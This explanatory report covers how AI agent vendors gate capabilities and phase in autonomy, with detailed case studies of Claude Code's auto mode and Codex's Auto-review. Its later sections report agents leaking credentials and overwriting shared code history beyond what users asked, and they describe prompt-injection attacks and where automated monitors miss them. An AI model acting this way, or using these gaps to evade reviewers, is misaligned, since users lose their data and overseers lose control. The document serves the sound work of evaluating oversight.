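# How AI agent products adopt capability gating and phased autonomy, and what forecasts predict

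## What capability gating and phased autonomy are, and what counts as adoption

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions in other software to finish a task. It might search a company's files, change a database record, send an email or pay a bill. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that no consensus definition exists and relies instead on common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps. Counting agents requires stricter criteria. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026),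 a survey of 30 products, included only those that could make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and could write to a computer as well as read from it. A tool is any function that the model can call, such as "look up order" or "issue refund".

Companies that sell AI agents restrict what the agents can do because they can make mistakes, such as paying the wrong bill. Capability gating means withholding an ability from users who have not met a condition, such as proving their identity. Phased autonomy means reducing in stages the human approval an agent needs, as evidence of its reliability builds up. Per-customer permissions are limits that vary by customer, set by either the vendor or the customer's own administrators.

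### A refund agent

Phased autonomy means letting an agent do more without human approval in stages. Suppose an online shoe shop buys a customer-support agent. For the first two months, the agent only drafts refunds. It reads a complaint, looks up the order and writes "refund $32, sole came off after a week", then a staff member checks the draft and pays the money. Because staff correct very few drafts, the shop then lets the agent issue refunds itself, but each one first requires an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse that one action. Some months later, the shop drops the prompt for refunds under $50 and keeps it for larger ones.

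Capability gating has a different trigger. The vendor might give the issue-refund tool only to shops that have verified their business identity. An unverified shop could run the agent for a year with flawless drafts and still be limited to drafting, because access depends on the shop's verification rather than the agent's record.

Per-customer permissions let each customer set different limits for the same agent. Suppose an electronics seller buys the agent too. It loses more money to fraudulent claims, so its administrators let the agent issue refunds on its own only under $10. The vendor might also forbid any shop to set the limit above $200. The two customers then run identical software under different rules, so whether the agent can issue a given refund on its own depends on the customer.

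The phased part of the example follows OpenAI's advice. Its guide lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but doesn't specify how much confidence is enough or who judges it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives a more exact rule. It tracks autonomy separately for each skill, so the same agent could issue small refunds alone while still only drafting replies to legal threats. To promote a skill, the system needs evidence of competence at it and a recorded human authorisation. If quality drops, the system demotes the skill automatically. *Soei* (2026), which proposes levels for coding agents, has a similar rule and gives the example of demoting an agent after a model upgrade makes its measured results worse. This matters commercially because vendors often replace the underlying model, and a record built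 up on the old one may not carry over. Without a demotion rule, phased autonomy is hard to distinguish from a vendor loosening its settings over time.

Gating can also apply to a whole model, rather than to a single tool as in the refund example. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers: deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously, stronger ones for registered users, and the strongest for vetted organisations with full logging.

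### Autonomy level and scope

Autonomy level is how far an agent may act without a person approving the action. Scope is the data, systems and actions that the agent can reach at all, whatever its autonomy level. People often run the two together, and they come apart easily. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which works through calculations in the background all day with nobody watching. Its autonomy is high and its scope tiny. Another agent might have dozens of tools and stop constantly to ask its user what to do. (Their word for roughly what scope means here is "agency"; IMDA's is "action-space".)

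In the shoe shop example, raising the refund limit from $50 to $100 changes the agent's autonomy but not the systems it can reach. Giving it access to the whole customer database so that it can answer questions about old orders changes its scope. Its authority over refunds stays the same, but a leak could now expose every customer's address, and approval prompts on refunds don't reduce that risk. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, expects 40% of enterprises to demote or retire autonomous agents by 2027. It says failures are most likely where organisations do not separate an agent's ability to act from the access they have given it.

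A list of permitted tools also does not fully define an agent's scope. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, note that permission to send mail does not determine which mail, and that two agents permitted one purchase each can make two purchases between them. Similarly, an agent that may issue a $49 refund without approval can pay out $196 in four refunds unless someone also caps the daily total. Wei and Xiong prefer to define an agent's authority by its effects, such as how much money it spends or what data it discloses and to whom. They specify such a model but do not yet measure one in operation.

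Reversibility applies to both dimensions. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) count drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, and want stricter control over sending. By that reasoning, the shoe shop's largest step was from drafting refunds to paying them, even though a person still approved every payment, because the shop may never recover a bad payment, whereas a bad draft wastes only a minute of somebody's time.

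### Two ladders of autonomy

A vendor that phases autonomy needs names for the phases and can borrow from a long tradition. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces that tradition to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles and to the SAE levels for self-driving cars. For AI agents, two scales are enough for most purposes.

Gartner's has four rungs:

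1. Observe. The agent has read-only access to defined data, and only the person who asked sees the output. Summarising documents belongs here.
2. Advise. The agent drafts and recommends, still with read-only access, and people carry out every action.
3. Act with approval. The agent can write data, send messages or change configurations, but only after explicit approval for every action.
4. Act autonomously. The agent acts within set limits, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results.

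Gartner warns that approvals on the third rung can give a false sense of safety when people are under time pressure or have approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many prompts.

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng and colleagues classify agents by what is left for the user to do. An operator plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives expertise and preferences to an agent that leads, and can ask for changes but may be unable to take control. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

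Gartner and Feng and colleagues use "observe" for opposite levels of autonomy. On Gartner's ladder it describes what the least autonomous agent does, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the human's role when the agent has full autonomy.

The refund agent fits both ladders, but imperfectly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a support queue that is the shopper, so applying their levels means treating the shop's staff as the user instead. IMDA's adaptation of these levels helps place the agent because its examples include payments. A human who must approve every payment is a collaborator, and one who must approve only payments above a preset amount is an approver.

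| What the refund agent does | Gartner | Feng and colleagues, following IMDA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts refunds; staff issue them | Advise | Operator |
| Issues each refund after approval | Act with approval | Collaborator |
| Issues small refunds alone, asks about large ones | Act autonomously for small refunds, act with approval for large ones | Approver |

At the last stage, one agent occupies two levels of Gartner's ladder. This fairly reflects how products work, and it is a reason to assign levels to types of action, as *The Digital Apprentice* does, rather than to whole agents. Staufer and colleagues had the same problem when they placed their 30 products, as of the end of 2025, on the five-role ladder. They rated ChatGPT Agent anywhere from collaborator to approver. Browser-based agents, which click through websites for the user, were mostly in the top two levels. On business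 platforms, a person typically had close control while designing an agent, but the finished agent often ran at the consultant level or above, triggered by an event such as an incoming email with no human involved.

Gartner blames failures on confusing an agent's scope with its autonomy, yet its own autonomy scale mixes the two by including read-only access in the definitions of its two lowest levels. Feng and colleagues' scale separates them more clearly. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before each step. But their proposed way of measuring autonomy partly undercuts this argument, because the result depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help that suffices determines the agent's level, so an agent that is better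 at the task will need less help and score higher.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent is technically able to do (C1 to C5) and another for what it is allowed to do (A1 to A5). An agent's permission level cannot exceed its capability level, and a risk review decides how far below that limit to set it. The paper describes two systems in use, each permitted one level below its capability. An agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data could plan and run the whole repair itself (C4), but it works under supervision (A3) because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data. An assistant for oil-field engineers can carry out tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can take back a wrongly sized piece of equipment once it is down a well. These examples show that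 an agent's capability is a poor guide to what its owner permits, though two cases from one company do not establish how common such a gap is.

### Four meanings of adoption

A claim that "most vendors have adopted approval limits" could mean at least four things. Vendors may offer the control. They may turn it on by default. Customers may have it switched on. Or the control may stop some actions that agents would otherwise have taken.

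The figures for these can differ widely. Suppose a market has ten vendors, each with 100 customers, and a control that makes refund agents ask before paying out more than a set amount.

| What someone counts | Invented figure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors that offer the control | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Vendors that ship it on by default | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Customers that have it switched on | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
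| Customers whose agents act differently because of it | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

Of the 400 customers, 250 come from the three vendors that turn the control on by default, which have 300 customers, 50 of whom turn it off. The other 150 turned it on themselves and come from the six vendors that leave it off by default, which have 600 customers. For half of the 400, the control has no effect, either because the shop has set the amount so high that no refund reaches it or because staff approve every request without reading it. Depending on what counts as adoption, the rate in this market could be 90% or 20%.

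The top two rows count vendors and the bottom two count customers, and the results can be very different. If the one vendor without the control had half of all customers, 90% of vendors would still offer it, but only half of customers could get it.

Most published evidence is about the top row. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop the agent for 20 of their 30 products, and a documented sandbox or similar isolation (a technical boundary on what the agent can touch) for 9. They relied on public documents and a few replies from companies and didn't test how the agents behaved, so they could have missed undocumented controls or counted ones that barely work. In one of their case studies, HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, requires approval of actions by default when a customer sets an agent up, but agents that start automatically, for instance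 after a change in the data, can run without any approval.

In a neighbouring field, too, controls can be switched on without being effective. Wei and Xiong report a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over the internet through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used connection standard. About 41% exposed their tools with no authentication, or check on who was calling. Of the servers that used OAuth, a standard method of granting limited access, 119 were tested, and every one had at least one authentication flaw. A flaw does not necessarily give everyone access, but a survey that asked only whether servers had authentication would have counted all 119 as adopters.

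### The adoption curve, and why defaults break it

An adoption curve plots the share of products, organisations or users that have a control against time. For many technologies the curve looks like a stretched S. It crawls at first, because few people have the thing and few others have seen it work. It steepens as each adopter makes the next one likelier, then flattens when hardly anyone is left to persuade. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic:

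a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here a(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. m is the midpoint, the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the speed. The formula follows from assuming that new adoption at any moment is proportional both to the share that already has the control and to the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. With a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint at year 5 and r equal to 1 per year, adoption is about 2% at year 1, 12% at year 3, 50% at year 5, 88% at year 7 and 98% at year 9. Getting from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 years, and doubling r halves that time.

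The formula is unreliable for forecasting from early figures. The curve just described gives 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7% for years 0, 1 and 2. A curve with the same r, a ceiling of only 30% and a midpoint at about year 3.8 gives 0.7%, 1.7% and 4.3%. No survey of agent customers could distinguish the two curves from those figures, but by year 9 the first reaches 98% and the second 30%.

The logistic curve also assumes that adopters decide one by one. A change of default breaks that assumption, because the vendor decides for every customer that has never touched the setting. In the invented market, suppose the six vendors that ship the control switched off all switch it on by default in the same week. The 450 customers that had left it off now have it on. If a sixth of them turn it off again, the number with the control switched on rises from 400 to 775, or from 40% to 77.5%, in about the time a software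 update takes to install. No curve fitted to earlier years would have predicted a jump that week. A vendor can cause an equally sudden drop by removing an approval prompt from its default settings.

The bottom row of the table need not change. The vendor set the default refund limit for those 375 extra customers, and if that limit is higher than any refund they ever pay, their agents will act exactly as before.

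## Claude Code: from approving every action to automated review by default

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A programmer types a request in a terminal or code editor, and the agent reads and edits files and runs shell commands, which can install software, delete a folder or publish a website. During 2026 Anthropic removed most approval prompts from the default settings and gave those decisions to an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks proposed actions. Most of the evidence on this case comes from figures Anthropic published on how people had been answering the prompts.

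### From prompts to automated review

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed a person's approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic first responded with an optional sandbox, where the agent can write to the project folder but has no network access by default. The agent can do less damage there, so it rarely has to ask for approval. The sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%.

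Users could reduce the number of prompts themselves by writing allow rules, which let any command matching a pattern run without a prompt. They could also start the agent with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which turns on bypass mode and removes almost all prompts and checks. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated machines.

Auto mode began as an alternative to that flag. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as an optional research preview for Team plan customers. It reached the individual Pro plan in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In early June Anthropic (2026) offered it, still as an option, to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It became generally available on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)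 announced that auto mode would become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, less than five months after the preview began. New sessions on those plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting.

In August, Enterprise customers and developers who connect to Claude through its API or another company's cloud stayed on manual approval. Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise plans. On 28 September, some three weeks late, Anthropic (2026) made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions "on every plan and provider", according to its changelog. Nine days earlier, it had moved these customers to a version of the reviewer with no extra charge, which removed one objection to the switch.

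Administrators can set a different starting mode or disable auto mode, and organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. On 29 September Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for some unattended runs, but on 16 October it returned them to manual. Manual mode is stricter in unattended runs because nobody is there to answer a prompt, so any action that needs approval fails unless a rule or script has approved it in advance.

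On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends automated review well beyond programmers. The published test data come only from Claude Code, and Anthropic said in February that software is easier to check than work in law, medicine or finance.

### How auto mode handles an action

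Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code that nobody needs any more. The agent lists the branches on the company's shared server and proposes to delete a batch of them. Anthropic documents a fixed order for deciding whether an action like this goes ahead:

1. Written rules come first. A deny rule stops the action, an ask rule brings up an approval prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one permitting every Python command, because they would let the agent avoid review.
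2. If no rule applies, reading files and editing files inside the project folder go ahead without review, apart from certain protected files and the first read outside the folder.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer, chiefly shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task.

The branch deletion reaches the third step, where the reviewer should block it because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's log of real incidents.

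According to the same article, the reviewer worked in two passes in March. The first quickly gave a yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. The second reasoned at length, but only about actions that the first had flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withheld the agent's own explanations, so that they couldn't sway the reviewer towards a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hidden instructions. As a result, the reviewer sometimes couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up the name of a job it proposed to delete or made it up.

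By default the reviewer blocks, among many other things, running code directly from the internet, sending sensitive data outside the company, deploying to production (the live system that customers use), mass deletion of cloud storage and disabling security tests. It allows the agent to install software components that the project already lists and to push, or upload, code to the project's own repository. In March the reviewer blocked pushes directly to the main branch, the version everyone shares. By November Anthropic allowed pushes to any branch, including main, except for non-main branches whose names mark them as publishing targets. Over the same months the company added new blocks, for instance on requests for a cloud machine's own credentials. The level of autonomy in "auto mode" therefore changed between March and November, even for customers who switched it on in March and never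 touched the setting again.

A user can lift many blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) isn't enough to lift the block, because it doesn't name a branch. Users can also add limits in the conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until that person withdraws the instruction. But the limit can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic advises a written deny rule for any limit that must stay in place.

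Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve a stricter category of actions, called hard denials, whatever the user has said. These include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anyone who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Each organisation can add its own hard denials and tell the reviewer which repositories, storage and web domains it trusts.

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on. Users can't change either threshold. The rule is meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something its user wouldn't want, but it depends on someone being there to answer the prompts. Under Anthropic's March rules, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. Under the November rules, the agent keeps working without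 running the blocked action.

### How much autonomy users were already giving

The best evidence on user behaviour before auto mode comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026. It analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Claude. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

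Anthropic interprets the increase as trust building gradually. If so, users were giving Claude Code more autonomy over time by changing their own settings, while Anthropic's default stayed the same. The data are consistent with this interpretation but don't fully establish it. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

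Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. However, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Such interruptions keep a project on course, but they are weak evidence that users were watching for dangerous commands.

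The longest runs grew too. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The typical turn stayed close to 45 seconds. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It also cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

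The overhang is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. Anthropic warns that METR's figure measures how hard a task is for a human, while turn length measures how long the agent ran. A long run also shows that someone let the agent continue, not necessarily that it did the work well. Some internal data are more relevant. From August to December 2025, the success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, those users work for the company that makes the tool, and a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded.

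A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that in about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. In Anthropic's August figures, users likewise intervened more in planning, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. The 39% shows that people read plans, but it doesn't measure caution, because many of the rejected plans were presumably just not what the user wanted.

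The 97% approval rate for single actions, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March, doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. People's settings are more telling:

| Behaviour in Claude Code, as Anthropic reported it in August 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands (June) | 49.5% |
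| Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

The share of users with allow rules was growing by about one percentage point a week, and many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is much the same thing. Rules this broad make the prompts close to useless. Nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one like this if both figures are shares of all active users, or about half had if they are shares of the rule-writers.

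Because of these habits, the August switch loosened oversight for some users and tightened it for others. Programmers who read every prompt lost a check, while those whose rules let any Python command run unseen gained one, because auto mode ignores such rules. The switch did least for the users with the least protection, those whose settings already named bypass mode as the starting mode. They kept that mode and were asked at most once whether to change it.

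Anthropic also had commercial reasons. It sells models built for hours of unattended work, which approval prompts interrupt. It reports that auto-mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. Those users had opted in, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of people who choose auto mode.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic rested its case for the switch largely on an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was under test. Partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.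 The totals it published are enough to fill in every cell of this table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Keeping the testers as a second check on auto mode would have caught six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the ones it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people as well. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

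The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A programmer might well pay more attention to a command that would wipe their own database, so 13.6% probably understates how well people do at work. But they would have to do more than six times as well to match auto mode. The steep decline over a session also fits the findings of studies of security warnings in older software.

The bigger problem is the experiment's choice of commands. When Anthropic tested the March version of the reviewer on 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the reviewer treated that as permission to overwrite shared history.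 When a researcher swaps a command into somebody's session, the user has made no request that partly covers it, so the experiment probably left out the kind of case where auto mode is weakest.

It also counted only catches, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks from March is reassuring on this point. At that rate, an agent making 250 harmless requests would be wrongly blocked about once, and would usually only have to retry. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained at least one block, so auto mode does change what agents do there, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were right.

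Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use in May and June. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

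The ratio could mislead because flagged sessions aren't a random sample. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 300 of the auto-mode sessions, the reported percentages would mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto-mode sessions, and auto mode would have no advantage. Nothing suggests that flagging was that uneven, but to rule it out, Anthropic would need to publish harmful sessions as a share of all sessions in each mode. Auto mode was also still optional in those months, so different people were using each mode.

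These results are good evidence that auto mode works better than approval prompts as most people were using them. They don't show that it works better than a person who reviews every action carefully, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. In March it wrote that for such a person auto mode is "arguably a regression", and in August it still advised customers to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

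### Hidden instructions and Willison's objection

The tests so far mostly concern agents that make mistakes. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic had two outside organisations test auto mode against attacks.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model working under the automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. The Claude result is weak evidence that auto mode itself works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with auto mode off and every check bypassed. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. The models resisted nearly every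 attack on their own, which left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

The other organisation, the safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built these attacks to find weak spots, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

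Anthropic arranged both evaluations and reported them in its own announcement. The next day, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, asked for more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment still got through. He also described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files with a named tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and copies out all the data it can reach. The command looks normal because fetching files before a test is routine.

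An exercise inside Anthropic supports his worry. In February 2026 a researcher there tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt hid, among routine steps, an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that a classifier has nothing anomalous to catch when the user supplies the malicious instruction, and that only limits on which files and networks the agent can reach would have stopped the attack. The exercise predates auto mode and the unconditional block on sending secrets out, and Anthropic hasn't reported repeating it with them in place.

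Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. This limits their scope, whereas auto mode changes their level of autonomy and leaves scope mostly unchanged. The two approaches are easy to combine, since Claude Code's sandbox works alongside auto mode. Anthropic recommended isolated environments when it launched auto mode in March, but by September it listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", with a sandbox as an optional extra layer.

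## OpenAI Codex: a sandbox with a second agent reviewing requests to leave it

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox by default, which is the kind of limit Willison prefers. Most of its actions therefore need no approval, and it has to request permission only to act outside the sandbox. Until April 2026, those requests normally went to the user. Users can now send them to a second agent instead, through a feature called Auto-review. Anthropic made its own automated reviewer the default within five months, but Auto-review was still optional in September.

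### The sandbox and the approval policy

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings. The sandbox mode mostly limits Codex's scope, because it determines what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy limits autonomy by determining when Codex must stop and ask.

By default, Codex on a programmer's own machine can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but must ask before editing files elsewhere or using the internet. The operating system enforces these limits, so a forbidden command fails even if the agent tries to run it. Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including the one that holds the project's version history. If the agent ruins the current files, the programmer can still restore earlier versions from that history, but could lose work not yet saved to it. If a folder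 has no version history, OpenAI recommends starting Codex in read-only mode.

Users can set the two layers separately. In read-only mode with approvals set to "never", Codex works through a project without asking the user anything and can't change any files. Full access mode removes both layers, and OpenAI advises against it.

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix a failing test. Codex edits the code and reruns the test several times without asking permission. It then finds that the test needs a software package that isn't installed. Downloading the package requires network access, so Codex has to ask permission.

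OpenAI's own staff responded to these requests much as Claude Code's users did. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a "sizable minority" had written rules allowing every command that began with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. Other users switched to full access or approved commands they didn't understand.

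### How Auto-review handles a request

OpenAI released Auto-review in late April 2026. It changes only who reviews Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. In the example, the request to download the package goes to a separate Codex agent that only decides whether that action should run. At launch, this reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact action proposed, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy forbids critical-risk actions altogether. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

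Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's receives tool results, so it can check whether the agent looked up the name of something it proposes to delete. But instructions hidden in those results can reach the reviewer as well as the main agent. The published tests don't show which choice is better. Attacks succeeded more often against Codex in the comparison Anthropic commissioned, but the two products also ran different models.

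After a denial, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the retry goes back through Auto-review. The reviewer considers the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

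### The 10,000-action snapshot

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved a request to leave it | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

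With Auto-review, three of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox interrupted a person, whereas all 720 would have with manual approval. That is 240 times fewer interruptions, which fits OpenAI's claim that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often.

The exact multiple is unreliable because it depends on only three stops. Two would have made it 360, and four would have made it 180. OpenAI also warns that the ratios vary with the kind of work and the sandbox settings. Manual mode lets a user approve a type of action for the rest of a session, so a real person might have faced fewer than 720 prompts. The reduction would still be very large under any of these assumptions.

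In the snapshot, the sandbox alone would have cut interruptions from 10,000 to 720 compared with asking the user before every action, without a model having to judge anything. But neither the user nor Auto-review checks the other 9,280 actions. A command that deletes an afternoon's unsaved work from the project folder can therefore run in Codex without review, whereas Claude Code's auto mode sends most shell commands to its reviewer even when they affect only the project folder.

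### What the tests found

OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases because its employees' ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions to measure. Auto-review denied 90.3% of cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases, which involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data to an outside destination.

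The 99.3% figure excludes some kinds of attack. When OpenAI included all its categories, among them destructive deletion and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed the missed cases mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of those cases didn't belong in the test. But irreversible deletion is one of the harms Auto-review exists to block, so 90.2% is the fairer headline figure until OpenAI publishes results on a test set without those cases.

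On a third test, MonitoringBench, Auto-review scored 96.1%. The scoring was more lenient there because a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even if the agent had already done damage by then.

To check for needless refusals, OpenAI ran the reviewer on requests its employees had approved in March, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. That figure measures agreement with users, and OpenAI built Auto-review partly because users approve things they shouldn't. The other 0.9% could be dangerous actions that the employees missed or harmless ones that the reviewer wrongly blocked. The same doubt applies to the seven refusals in the snapshot.

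OpenAI says Auto-review isn't a security guarantee. OpenAI's own human and automated testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI also doesn't present Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox.

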